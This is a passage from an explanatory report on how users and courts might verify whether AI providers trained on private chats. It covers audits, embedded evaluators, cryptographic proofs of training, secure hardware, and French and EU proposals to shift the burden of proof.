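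None of these tasks includes checking whether OpenAI keeps its promises about users' conversations, but some of the evaluators will see relevant material. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI as offering source code, checkpoints and training data when an assessment needs them. An evaluator reading a model's attempts at a task might notice that the question came from a real user. However, an evaluator looking for deceptive models has little reason to check whether that user had opted out, and may have no way to do so.

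The terms would also restrict an evaluator who did find something. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls it essential that Apollo has the right to explain publicly what limited its work. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from Transluce, states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce's full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but the ban on publishing results about internal-only models would cover a system like the one behind the Navier–Stokes proof.

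Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators have "very narrow scopes" and no access to Slack, where employees message each other (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). That would be a serious gap in a case like the chemist's, because if somebody at the provider had heard a rumour about her work and passed it on, the evidence would more likely be in a message than in a training record. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such assessments and that it expects to make the assessments deeper over time.

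Proposals for better assessments have similar priorities. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends starting with how a company monitors its internal AI agents, what permissions and security controls apply to them, and whether models behave as intended. User data is not on the list, though a review of permissions could show whether research agents can open stored chats. The paper also notes that employees may tell a visiting evaluator about concerns they have not raised with management.

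Anthropic has shown that outsiders can study users' chats without reading them. In a pilot, it used its own software to analyse about 250,000 consumer conversations for each of three groups, at Stanford, Oxford and METR. The groups chose the settings for the analysis and tested them on the WildChat dataset. Anthropic's legal and privacy teams reviewed the settings before the real run. According to Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations*, the researchers never received raw transcripts or anything that identified users.

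An inspector could use a similar arrangement to search a training dataset for the chemist's salt without seeing anyone else's chats. That would ease the privacy problem, but the provider would still run the search, so the inspector would need a way to check that the provider had searched the real dataset and reported every match.

### What security certificates cover

Providers often answer questions about data with a security certificate or audit report. Business customers commonly ask for a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on the company's controls, such as limits on who can open customer data. The report must cover security, and the company can choose to include confidentiality and privacy. An ISO 27001 certificate shows that a company's system for managing security risks meets an international standard.

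Both are useful evidence about direct access, because a company with no access controls would struggle to pass, but they are much weaker evidence about training. An auditor may confirm that only authorised staff can open stored chats, but those staff may include the company's own training team. A favourable report doesn't show that opted-out chats stay out of training datasets unless the audit specifically tested for that.

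Auditors also test samples. Suppose one access in 1,000 is improper, and the auditor checks 25 at random. The chance of finding at least one improper access is 1 − 0.999²⁵, or about 2.5%. A sample of 25 is reasonable for an audit meant to find widespread failures, but it is very unlikely to catch the one employee who read the chemist's notes.

### Employees who come forward

An employee might know about an improper access that an auditor's sample missed. Former employees and internal documents revealed how some Amazon staff used sellers' data. An insider at an AI company could explain why a team chose to work on a particular problem, or say whether it ignored an opt-out.

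The law protects some of these disclosures better than others. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects certain employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic risks or violations of that law. Misuse of a chemist's notes would not count as a catastrophic risk. An older California law protects employees who reasonably believe they are reporting a violation of any state or federal law, so it could cover a report that a company deceived consumers about training. It would help less if the company had only broken a contract with a business customer. The EU's whistleblower rules fit better because they expressly cover breaches of privacy and data protection law.

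These laws mostly protect people who report to the authorities or through official channels. An employee who sends the chemist's access log to her may be breaking a confidentiality agreement, even if the log proves the chemist right. The risk of losing money can also discourage people from speaking out. In 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements under which they could lose their vested shares if they criticised the company. OpenAI then dropped those terms.

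What insiders can prove depends on where in the company they worked. Somebody who managed access to stored chats could perhaps name the colleague who opened the chemist's chat. An engineer who assembled the training dataset might know that a faulty filter had let in 50,000 chats from people who had opted out. That evidence would prove that the company broke its promise, and could be enough to start a lawsuit or an investigation. But if the company had already removed the links between chats and users' accounts, the engineer couldn't tell the chemist whether her chat was one of them.

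## Technical proofs of what a model was trained on

An inspector who searches a dataset can't tell whether somebody removed the awkward parts beforehand. A provider could make later edits detectable by publishing a short fingerprint of the dataset, which cryptographers call a commitment. It is usually a hash, a code computed from the data. The widely used hash function SHA-256 turns "hello" into a code beginning 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into one beginning 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 code. If the provider publishes the code for its dataset on 1 May and later shows the inspector an edited version, the codes won't match.

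### Looking up one conversation

The chemist would need everybody else's chats to recompute that code herself. A structure called a Merkle tree lets her check that her chat is in the dataset without seeing the others. Suppose the dataset holds eight chats and hers is number 3. The provider hashes each chat, then hashes the eight codes in pairs to get four, those four to get two, and those two to get one, which it publishes. It sends her the code for chat 4, the joint code for chats 1 and 2, and the joint code for chats 5 to 8. She hashes her own copy, combines it with those codes, and checks that the result matches the published code. With a billion chats, she would need only 30 codes.

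To show a user that her chat is absent, the provider can sort the list by code before committing to it. It can then show her two neighbouring entries, one with a code just below her chat's and one just above, which leaves no place for hers. Someone would have to check once that the whole list is in order.

But these checks only find exact copies. If the provider removed the chemist's name before adding her chat to the dataset, the cleaned chat would have a different code from the original, so the provider could truthfully prove that the original was absent. The provider could avoid this by committing to the chats before cleaning them, or by letting her download the cleaned copy. Neither would help find an exam question derived from her notes.

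*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a more flexible design, in which a provider commits to its dataset and auditors can later ask the provider to compute something from the hidden data. An auditor could ask how many passages mention the chemist's salt together with a warming step. The count would include near-copies but wouldn't show whose they were.

A commitment proves that the list hasn't changed, but not that the provider trained its model on that list. A dishonest provider could commit to a clean dataset and train on a different one.

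### Rerunning parts of the training

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, tried to find a way to verify whether a model was trained on the data its provider lists, a problem they called proof-of-training-data. In their scheme, the provider gives a verifier its dataset, training code and a series of checkpoints. The verifier picks two checkpoints, repeats the training between them on the listed data, and checks whether the result is close to the second checkpoint. The two won't be identical, because the hardware introduces small random differences.

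A provider might train on secret data and then invent a training history that ends at the same model. To prevent this, the scheme uses the dataset's hash to set the model's random starting parameters and the order of the training texts. Changing one letter in the dataset changes the whole order, so the provider can't easily work backward from a finished model to a false list of training texts.

Rerunning is expensive, so the verifier also uses a cheaper test. Models briefly become unusually good at predicting text they have just trained on. The test measures

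memorisation = average surprise on texts kept out of training − surprise on the listed text

This effect should peak at the first checkpoint after the model trained on the text, then fade. The test works better than most membership tests because the verifier can examine that checkpoint and average over many texts. Checking 1% of the data this way would take about 1.3% as much computing as the original training.

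The team tried its methods on GPT-2 and on other open models with up to 1 billion parameters. The methods caught invented checkpoints and histories spliced together from two training runs. The memorisation test missed secretly added data because the verifier didn't know which extra texts to test. Repeating the affected stretch of training revealed the added data, even when it made up only 5% of that stretch.

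The chemist's notes would be a far smaller addition. Suppose a training run has 1,000 stretches, the provider hid her chats in one, and the verifier repeats 20 at random. The chance that the verifier repeats the one with her chats is 2%. Even if it does, her chats might change the model less than the hardware's random differences do. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that an efficient check will almost certainly miss a false list that differs from the true one by only a few texts. Their scheme also requires the provider to show the verifier its data and model, and it doesn't cover reinforcement learning.

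The software described in *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) keeps a much more detailed record. It signs an entry for every update of the model, with a fingerprint of the data and compact summaries of the parameters before and after. Each entry depends on the one before it, so nobody can delete one unnoticed. The software also repeats a random 1% of the updates during training. A verifier can later ask whether a particular text was included or excluded. With a model of about 2 billion parameters, the software made training at most 19% slower and used at most 11% more memory.

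The system detected nearly all attempts to add enough data to poison a model, but a single chat could still get through. If the provider slipped the chemist's notes into one update, the software would have about a 1% chance of repeating that update. If the provider slipped undeclared chats into 300 updates, the chance of repeating at least one of them would be about 95%. The method is therefore much better at detecting systematic use of undeclared chats than at resolving one person's complaint.

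The fast version also relies on a deliberately obscured program that runs on the trainer's own machines. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't forge or alter this program, but a large AI company might be able to. Liu and Sharma mention a stronger cryptographic alternative, which would be slower.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) defines a zero-knowledge proof of training as a provider's proof that it correctly trained a model on a dataset it has committed to, while keeping both the model and the dataset secret.

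The provider first writes the training calculation as equations and commits to the numbers in them. The verifier then checks the equations at random points. This works because two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points. If the verifier picks a point at random from about 2²⁵⁴ numbers, then

P(a false equation passes one check) ≤ d ÷ 2²⁵⁴

which is effectively zero. Unlike repeating a sample of updates, a proof that covers every step would catch a single altered chat.

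These proofs take a long time to produce. An earlier system, Kaizen, took about 15 minutes to prove one training step of a small image model. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *zkLoRA*, reached language models with 13 billion parameters by proving only a form of fine-tuning that leaves the main model fixed and trains a small set of added parameters. Proving one step on one example took between 122 and 249 seconds, depending on the model, and checking the proof took less than 4. The proving time is about a thousand times as long as the step itself, according to Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*. At 249 seconds each, 10,000 examples would take 29 days, not counting the time needed to commit to the numbers.

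*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) cut the time to between 17 and 31 seconds per step for the same kind of fine-tuning, and tied the proof to records of where the data came from. Proofs of full training are much further off. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reported an estimate that such a proof would take about 500,000 times as much computing as the training.

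In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang argued in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that a different design could reduce the burden on training to between 2% and 10%. The provider would commit to its data and starting parameters, then to intermediate results as training proceeded. Devices on the network cables between the provider's computers would independently record the traffic, and an auditor would later demand proofs for randomly chosen pieces of the training. Nobody has built this system. The team lists thirteen open problems and expects a working version to take about three years. The design also leaves out reinforcement learning.

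A narrower proof might help the chemist sooner. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the provider commits to a checkpoint, an auditor then chooses some texts, and the provider proves how well the model predicts them without revealing its parameters. The main calculations took 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model and a text of 512 tokens. Despite the system's name, this proves nothing directly about training data. But it could give outsiders reliable scores from an internal model. Tests for planted markers need such scores, and providers rarely supply them. If the chemist had drawn "the Velmor step" at random from 1,000 names, an auditor could have the provider score all 1,000 and see where hers ranked.

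### Chips that sign a record of the training

Using secure hardware takes far less computation than producing a mathematical proof. Some processors can run software in a sealed area of memory that the machine's owner can't read or change. In a process called attestation, the processor computes a fingerprint of the software and uses a secret key to sign a statement of what it ran. In principle, a provider could show a signed statement that a particular program trained a particular model on a dataset with a particular fingerprint.

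In *PAL\*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) built such a system with an Intel processor and an NVIDIA GPU, the kind of chip that does most of the calculation in AI. The system hashes each training record as the model uses it, so the provider can't swap the data after the check. With this system, training GPT-2 from scratch took up to 5.6% longer, and fine-tuning models with about 4 to 8 billion parameters took up to 2.3% longer.

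Those figures leave out the overhead of running in secure mode. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured that overhead at 10% to 13% for training models of about 41 to 43 billion parameters on eight GPUs. A frontier provider uses thousands of GPUs at once, but Chantasantitam and colleagues leave proofs for training across many machines to future work.

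With attestation, the user has to trust Intel and NVIDIA instead of the provider. That is an improvement if the chip makers have no interest in her batteries. But the provider usually controls the building where the machines are kept, and Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude physical attacks from their analysis. In October 2025, academic researchers demonstrated a physical attack called TEE.fail. They attached equipment costing less than $1,000 to a server's memory and extracted signing keys that would let an attacker forge attestations. A large company would have the opportunity to do this to its own servers, but it would be taking a serious legal risk.

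### Proving that nothing else was used

Even if one of these methods worked perfectly and the provider proved that it trained model B on a list that didn't include the chemist's notes, the notes could still have influenced B. The provider might have trained an earlier model, A, on the notes, then had A write a million chemistry questions for B's training. Every proof about B would still be correct, because B's list would contain only text written by a model.

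Baker and colleagues divide the verification of AI rules into two tasks: checking that declared uses of computers follow the rules, and checking that there were no undeclared uses. All the methods above mainly check declared training. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) gives a simple example of what they can miss, in which a developer trains first on a private dataset and then on a declared one. A proof that covers only the second stage can't detect the first. Liao and colleagues take the main model as given, and Liu and Sharma give the verifier the starting parameters without requiring proof of where they came from.

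To close the gap, the provider would have to extend the proof back to the model's random starting parameters and do the same for every model that wrote, filtered or scored any of the training data. Chantasantitam and colleagues describe how to link attestations for successive stages into such a chain. Reinforcement learning makes the chain harder to build, because the model generates much of the data during training and nobody can commit to that data beforehand. If an employee read the chemist's chat and wrote a training question from memory, even a complete chain would show only a new question from an apparently legitimate source.

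Another approach is to monitor computers for undeclared training. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes recording network traffic and rechecking random samples of it. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes protocols for showing that a data centre isn't training a frontier model. These ideas suit international agreements, where the worry is an enormous secret training run. But fine-tuning a model on a few hundred selected chats takes so little computing that a provider could probably do it on unmonitored machines.

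A published fingerprint of the finished model would let outsiders use the argument from dates too, even without a list of the training data. If the fingerprint was published before the chemist wrote her notes, the notes could not have changed that model. The provider would then only have to prove that its agents used exactly this model when they found the salt treatment. That proof would also establish what the agents had read, so an inspector could search that material for her notes. Proofs about a model's answers are more advanced than proofs about training. Xia and colleagues list a commercial system that proves the answers of a 31-billion-parameter model at 53 tokens per second on one GPU.

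This would not have settled the Navier–Stokes dispute, because OpenAI kept training its model during the search. It also can't show that a provider didn't use chats older than the model. But it doesn't require accounting for every source of data, and a provider could start publishing fingerprints of its models now at almost no cost.

### Keeping the conversation from the provider

A provider that never had the chemist's notes doesn't need to prove that it left them out of training. Confidential computing uses the same secure hardware to try to keep the notes from the provider. Before sending a message, her device asks the provider's server for an attestation and checks that the server is running approved software that doesn't store or forward chats. It then encrypts the message so that only the sealed part of the server can read it. If the hardware and software work as designed, the provider's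 staff can't read the text, whereas zero data retention relies on the provider's promise to discard it.

The slowdown from confidential computing is no longer a good reason to refuse to use it. Asad and Grunseid, who work for a confidential computing company, found that it made a 229-billion-parameter model answer about 1.5% more slowly on four GPUs and about 3% more slowly on eight. Poor configurations reduced the model's speed by 30% to 40%. They measured only speed and assumed that the security works.

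Apple has used a design of this kind, Private Cloud Compute, since 2024 for AI requests that its devices can't handle. Meta and Google announced similar services in 2025. Businesses can also rent suitable machines from Google and Microsoft and run an open model on them. But ordinary ChatGPT and Claude accounts don't work this way, and providers that check for misuse may be reluctant to give up access to chats with their most capable models.

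The chemist could also run a model on her own computer. The memory it needs is roughly

bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Compressed to 4 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters needs about 4 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. A model with a trillion parameters needs about 500 gigabytes, which takes an expensive server. Her university could buy a server like that, but she would have to trust its administrators with her notes.

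| Method | What the user has to trust | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment to a dataset | That the provider trained on the committed list | Standard cryptography; no routine use by the big chatbot providers for users' chats |
| Rerunning parts of the training | A verifier who sees the data and the model, and the luck of the sample | Research on models of up to about 2 billion parameters |
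| Zero-knowledge proof of fine-tuning | The cryptography, and the origin of the main model | Research on models of up to 13 billion parameters |
| Attested training | The chip makers, the software, and that nobody has tampered with the machines | Hardware on sale; research on models of up to 8 billion parameters |
| Confidential computing for queries | The same, and that somebody competent has checked the software | In use in some services |
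| Model on the user's own machine | The user's own computer and software | In everyday use, with less capable models |

Connected tools are still a risk, since a web search for her salt and a warming step would reveal the idea to the search company. She can prevent this by disconnecting the computer from the network, which is a test of privacy that needs no cryptography. She could then discuss the unpublished result with the local model and use the strongest commercial model only for questions that don't reveal it. Those questions are hard to recognise, because a long series of general questions about one family of salts may reveal what she is working on.

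## Rules proposed to protect users and shift the burden of proof

The chemist could keep her best ideas off commercial models, but she would lose much of their help. Legislators, mathematicians and legal scholars have proposed rules that would let her share those ideas with less risk. Some rules would make providers disclose more about training or prove in court that they did not use her work, and others would limit what providers may do with conversations. The legislators mostly had novels, songs and newspaper articles in mind, which the law protects much better than unpublished scientific ideas.

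### What the law protects in the chemist's notes

Copyright covers her sentences as soon as she writes them, but not the salt treatment, because American copyright law expressly excludes ideas, processes and discoveries. European law draws a similar line. In *Baker v. Selden* (1879), the US Supreme Court held that copyright in a book about a bookkeeping system did not stop other people from using the system. Copyright therefore doesn't stop a model from describing the treatment in new words.

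Trade secret law can protect the treatment itself, if its secrecy makes it valuable and she has taken reasonable steps to protect it. Typing it into a chatbot may undo that protection. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court said that people lose their property right in a secret when they disclose it to someone with no duty to keep it confidential. A business contract with a confidentiality clause should preserve the secret, but if she used a personal account whose terms allow training and human review, the provider can argue that she gave it away. Mathematicians may have no trade secret, since an approach to a theorem rarely has commercial value. And anyone may use a secret they discovered independently, so even with a strong claim, she would have to prove that the provider got the treatment from her conversations, which is hard to do.

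A contract can protect any idea the parties agree to protect, and California courts sometimes enforce even an unwritten promise. In *Desny v. Wilder* (1956), the state's supreme court held that a film producer might have to pay for a story idea if he had accepted it knowing that the writer expected payment. But chatbot users accept written terms before they type anything, and terms that allow training make it hard to argue that the company made an unwritten promise not to train.

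The chemist's position depends mostly on the type of account she has. With a business contract, she has a right but can't tell whether the provider has violated it, so rules on disclosure and proof would help her. With a personal account, she may have no such right, and only rules on the provider's conduct would change that.

### What providers would have to disclose

Thom's demand is the most specific. He wants any provider that categorically denies using someone's conversations to disclose the basis for the denial. In his case, that means his product and privacy settings, the relevant datasets and checkpoints, and what OpenAI means by "de-identified data derived from usage".

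Some of this would be easy for a provider. It could send a user the history of her own settings without revealing anything about anyone else, and it could define "de-identified data" in a paragraph. Dates are a little more sensitive because they show how quickly the company turns conversations into models. The contents of the datasets are the hardest to disclose because they include other people's chats. But Thom could have learned a lot from just his settings and the date of the newest user conversation in the training data.

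A duty that applies only to companies that issue denials would give them a reason not to issue any. It would work better if it applied when a user asked a question, for example after a provider announced a result that matched her unpublished work. A provider that releases 372 results in a day might then receive hundreds of questions, but software could answer the ones about settings and dates.

Mathematicians have also proposed rules for announcing results. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) has nine members, including Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten. It formed after OpenAI approached some of the members about an external advisory board. According to AGMAI, its members take no payment for the work and have no power to make decisions at any company.

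AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (29 September 2026) drew on more than 600 replies from mathematicians. It recommends that, for each result, the company publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of the model's reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost. The company should also document how it came to use AI on that problem. If it releases many results at once, it should explain how it chose the problems and how many others of similar difficulty its models failed to solve.

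These rules would help reveal hints and human steering, which are otherwise hard to detect. A company that had started work because of a rumour would have to say so, and the prompts would show whether somebody had passed on a key idea. But none of the group's five norms for an initial release covers whether the model was trained on users' conversations, so OpenAI could follow all five without answering Thom's question.

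The group's advice is also voluntary. Its first request was for companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use, and a week later OpenAI released its 372 results from such a model. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on OpenAI's October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) accused the company of ignoring the group's central premise and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. The advice seems to have had some effect, since OpenAI reported roughly how many problems it had tried, but it published the prompts for only ten results.

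Two laws already require disclosure. The EU's AI Act obliges providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using a template from the European Commission. For websites, they must list only the top 10% of domain names by the amount of text supplied. Emmanuel Maurel, a member of the French National Assembly, complains in *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des affaires culturelles* (2026) that authors can't use such a list to find out whether a provider used their work. Providers must also state whether they trained on users' interactions with the model, but a "yes" covers millions of people, so it doesn't tell any one of them whether their own conversations were used.

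California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers to post a high-level summary of the datasets they used. The summary must give the sources or owners of the data and say when the developer collected it and whether it includes personal information. The law sets no penalty of its own. xAI has challenged it in court as a forced disclosure of trade secrets, and in March a federal judge refused to suspend it while the case continues. The trade secret objection may have some force against a detailed list of sources, but it has very little against a statement that a company trains on its users' chats, since OpenAI's chief research officer has already made one on X.

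To help the chemist, a disclosure would have to cover her account. Before removing her name from her chats, the provider could record in her account that some of them went into the May dataset. It would add nothing to the training copy, so nobody could use that copy to identify her. Her settings page would list the datasets that used her conversations. No law requires this, and an inspector would still have to check that the records were accurate and that they covered material derived from her chats, such as exam questions.

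### A presumption that the provider used the work

Under a rebuttable presumption, a court treats something as true until the other side disproves it. The proposals for AI would require the claimant to show a credible sign that a provider had used a work. The provider would then have to prove that it had not.

A recent case shows why authors want the burden of proof shifted. Like Company, a Hungarian press publisher, sued Google over its Gemini chatbot, and a Budapest court asked the EU's Court of Justice for guidance. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), delivered on 3 November, the Court of Justice's adviser concluded that nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles. He therefore considered the questions about training hypothetical. He accepted that the chatbot had presumably used the articles to answer users' queries. The publisher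 could cite the chatbot's answers, but it had no comparable access to the training data. The opinion does not bind the Court of Justice, which could rule in early 2027.

#### The French bill and the European Parliament

France has come closest to passing a presumption into law. On 8 April 2026, the French Senate unanimously adopted a bill introduced by Senator Laure Darcos. Under the Sénat's *Proposition de loi relative à l'instauration d'une présomption d'utilisation des contenus culturels* (2026), a civil court would presume that an AI provider had used a copyrighted work if a single sign from the system's development, deployment or output made this plausible. Maurel, who reported on the bill for the Assembly's culture committee, gives examples such as proof that the developer used pirate libraries, a model that can reproduce long passages, and output in an artist's style.

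The presumption covers only whether use occurred. The Conseil d'État, which advises the French government and parliament on legislation, stressed in March that a judge would still have to decide whether the use was unlawful. It found no constitutional obstacle to the bill and no conflict with EU law.

Providers object that nobody can prove a particular text was not among the billions in a model's training data. Maurel replies that a company which chooses its training data is responsible for keeping track of it, as in other industries, and that the bill would encourage better records. This is a good answer for future models but a poor one for existing models. The Senate's text would apply to lawsuits already under way, so a provider might need records it never had a legal reason to keep.

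Alexandre Rudoni, a lawyer at Hogan Lovells Cadwalader, makes a different objection in Journal du Net's *Présomption d'utilisation* (2026). He argues that works from the same genre or period nearly always resemble each other, so almost any author could trigger the presumption. He expects "copyright trolling", in which people bring weak claims to extract settlements. Maurel thinks lawsuits are too expensive for that, and hopes that providers will buy licences before anyone sues. An editorial in a French law journal, *De la « petite loi » à la grande ambition* (2026), supports the bill, arguing that secrecy about training data deprives authors of their right to a remedy.

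The industry has also warned that some models might leave France. This warning is hard to test because the industry named no models, according to *Les Français privés de certaines IA ?* (Boero, 2026).

Members of the Assembly proposed several ways to narrow the bill. Thevenot's *Amendement N° AC15* (2026) would have required several serious signs that agreed with one another. Another amendment, published by the Assemblée nationale, would have exempted providers that meet the AI Act's transparency duties. The committee passed the bill unchanged, but the full Assembly ran out of time to debate it in June. On 18 November the committee voted for a compromise amendment, according to Burnod's *Assemblée nationale / PPL Darcos : l'amendement de compromis voté en commission* (2026). The Assembly ran out of time again the next day, according to Journal du Net's *La proposition de loi Darcos n'a pas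 pu être examinée* (2026). The bill was still not law in early December.

The European Parliament called for a similar presumption of use in *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), a resolution it passed in March by 460 votes to 71. The presumption would apply to providers that are not fully transparent about copyrighted works. Unlike under the French bill, a provider could avoid it by opening its records. The resolution has no legal force. The European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026) welcomed it in July. In September the Commission began a consultation on possible copyright measures, which closed on 3 November, according to The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026).

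#### Whether it would work for private chats

Neither proposal would help the chemist much. Her notes are a copyrighted text, so a French court might presume that the provider had used them. But that use would be lawful if she had agreed to training. Even if she had not, copyright would protect only her wording, not the treatment she wants to protect.

A legislature could write a similar rule for confidential ideas, and there are precedents. The owner of a patented manufacturing process often can't see how a competitor makes its product. Under American patent law, the court presumes that the competitor used the process if the owner shows a substantial likelihood that it did and has made a reasonable but unsuccessful effort to find out. China's unfair competition law goes further. Since 2019, the owner of a trade secret has been able to shift the burden of proof by showing that the other side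 had an opportunity to obtain the secret and used substantially the same information.

The Chinese rule would be very harsh on AI providers. An ordinary competitor rarely has an opportunity to read a chemist's notes, so proof that it had one is useful evidence. A chatbot provider has that opportunity with every user, so the rule would depend on the resemblance alone.

A resemblance is also weaker evidence for chats than for famous books. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a provider trained on a well-known novel, and that some resemblance appears 80% of the time if it did and 40% if it did not. A resemblance then raises the probability of use to 67%. The chemist's initial estimate was 5%, and the same evidence raised it only to 9.5%. A civil court might accept a presumption that is right about two times out of three, but not one that is right about one time in ten.

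### What false accusations would cost

In the earlier example, 420 chemists saw a matching result, but the provider had used the notes of only 40 of them. Suppose that all 420 sue, and that the provider loses every case in which it can't disprove use. (All the figures here are invented.)

The outcome depends on the provider's records. Suppose that an innocent provider can clear itself in 95% of cases if it recorded which datasets drew on each account, but in only 30% if it cut the links between accounts and datasets and kept no such record. Suppose also that a provider that did use the user's data can never clear itself.

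The court could also require a second sign, as Thevenot's amendment would have. Suppose the provider's result also contains an unusual notation from the notes in half of the 40 true cases but only 5% of the 380 false ones.

| What triggers the presumption | Provider's records | Correct findings of use | Wrong findings of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| One resemblance | Links cut, no note on the account | 40 | 266 |
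| One resemblance | Note on the account | 40 | 19 |
| Two independent signs | Links cut, no note on the account | 20 | 13 |
| Two independent signs | Note on the account | 20 | 1 |

Requiring a second sign and keeping better records remove nearly the same number of wrong findings, but requiring a second sign also removes half of the correct ones. This supports Maurel's view that a presumption is reasonable if providers can keep the records needed to rebut it, and Rudoni's view of what would happen if they can't.

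If each case costs $100,000 to defend, the 380 false claims would cost the provider $38 million even if it won them all. It would save money by paying any claimant who asked for less than $100,000, which is how trolling works. With two signs, the provider would have to defend only 19 false claims, at a cost of $1.9 million.

Shifting the burden of proof to companies would harm some scientists. A researcher at an AI company who had found the treatment independently could lose the credit for it because the employer kept poor records. Users with good evidence would also suffer if judges became used to dismissing weak claims.

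For private chats, a narrower rule would make more sense. The user would first have to show that her contract or settings forbade training, and then offer strong evidence of it, such as a very low p-value on a test for a planted marker, or a model that repeats a peculiar mistake from her notes. The court would then appoint an expert to search the provider's records, and would presume that the provider had trained on her chats only if it refused the search or had not kept the records. Rudoni points out that French claimants can already ask for a court-appointed expert without any presumption. But an expert who finds no records can't help the claimant, and the presumption would give the provider a reason to keep them.

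### What providers may do with conversations

#### Consent and payment

Cao proposes requiring providers to get explicit consent before they train on anyone's ideas, including those from personal accounts. Users would decide separately for each idea whether the provider may store it, review it or train on it. If the provider used an idea against the user's wishes, it would have to remove that idea's influence from its models.

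Few people change a default setting, so a provider that switched to opt-in would probably lose most of its conversation data, and its models might improve more slowly for everyone. But the loss may be smaller than it sounds. Until August 2025, Anthropic trained only on conversations from consumers who opted in, and it still competed with companies that trained by default. Tencent's useful dataset was less than 2% of one day's traffic. A provider could also offer discounts to users who opt in.

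An opt-in default would not restrict direct access or aggregate analysis, and users would find it as hard to verify that a provider respects a refusal as to verify that it respects an opt-out. Removing one idea's influence from a finished model would also require retraining it.

Cao also wants providers to give credits, access or royalties to users whose ideas improve a model. Nobody can yet measure what one conversation contributed, and an equal split would underpay the most valuable contributions. If a million conversations together added $10 million in value, each would earn $10, which might be generous for a question about holiday plans but far too little for a year of battery research. Payment makes more sense if the provider deliberately selects an expert's work, because it then knows whose work it wants and could ask first.

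#### Keeping research teams away from conversations

Investment banks separate the staff who advise on mergers from the staff who trade shares, so that traders can't profit from clients' secrets. AI providers could similarly bar their teams that do mathematics or biology from seeing users' conversations. Amazon accepted a broader restriction on its sellers' data in 2022.

The rule would have to cover training as well as staff access, because researchers who cannot read users' chats may still use a model that learned from them. Anthropic told the Copenhagen team that its molecular biologists could not see transcripts and that Claude had not trained on them, which, taken literally, describes such an arrangement. A provider could make this a standing rule by doing its own research only with models trained without conversation data. Those models might be worse, but the public experiments suggest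 that the difference would be modest.

Auditors could check the rule more easily than most promises, because they could examine the research team's access permissions and the origin of one family of models without tracing the history of one chemist's chat. Employees could still pass on rumours in conversation, which no rule can prevent.

#### Loyalty and competition

The legal scholars Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog have proposed that companies entrusted with people's data should owe them a duty of loyalty, which would forbid using the data against their interests. Trying to publish a user's idea before she does would clearly breach this duty. In 2019, Lina Khan and David Pozen criticised the related idea of "information fiduciaries" because a company's directors already owe duties to shareholders, whose interests often conflict with users'. Lawyers and doctors have the same conflict and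 still owe duties to their clients and patients. But those professions have had centuries to work out what their duties require, while a court would have to decide from scratch whether counting users' questions about battery salts is disloyal.

A ban on competing with users would be more definite. The EU's Digital Markets Act already bars the largest platforms from using their business customers' non-public data to compete with them. It applies only to services that the European Commission has designated, and it protects businesses that reach customers through a platform. The chemist uses a chatbot as a tool, so she probably wouldn't qualify even if the Commission designated her provider.

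A general ban would invite abuse. Anyone could paste a list of 4,000 open problems into a chatbot and claim that its provider could no longer work on them. The provider would also have to search its users' chats to find out which problems to avoid, which is what the users are afraid of. The same difficulty arose in September, when a mathematician at OpenAI asked Buckmaster for details of his work to avoid competing with it.

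Researchers could avoid this problem by filing dated descriptions of their unpublished results with an independent organisation. Before announcing a discovery, the provider would send its own result to the organisation, which would check for a match. If it found one, the provider would have to wait three months or offer to publish jointly. The provider would learn nothing about results it had not already found. Researchers could still file vague claims, so the organisation would have to require a real result, such as a proof of a partial theorem or measurements from working cells. It would also need experts whom both sides trusted to keep the results confidential.

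#### Penalties and audits in contracts

A university can write penalties into its contract without waiting for new laws, but they will mostly be ineffective without a right to audit. As another invented example, suppose the contract sets damages at $50 million if the provider trains on chats by the university's researchers, and that this training would be worth $1 million to the provider. A breach is unprofitable if the chance of proof is above 2%. If the chance is only 0.1%, the expected loss is $50,000, too little to deter the provider. A yearly audit that would catch a breach one time in ten raises the expected loss to $5 million.

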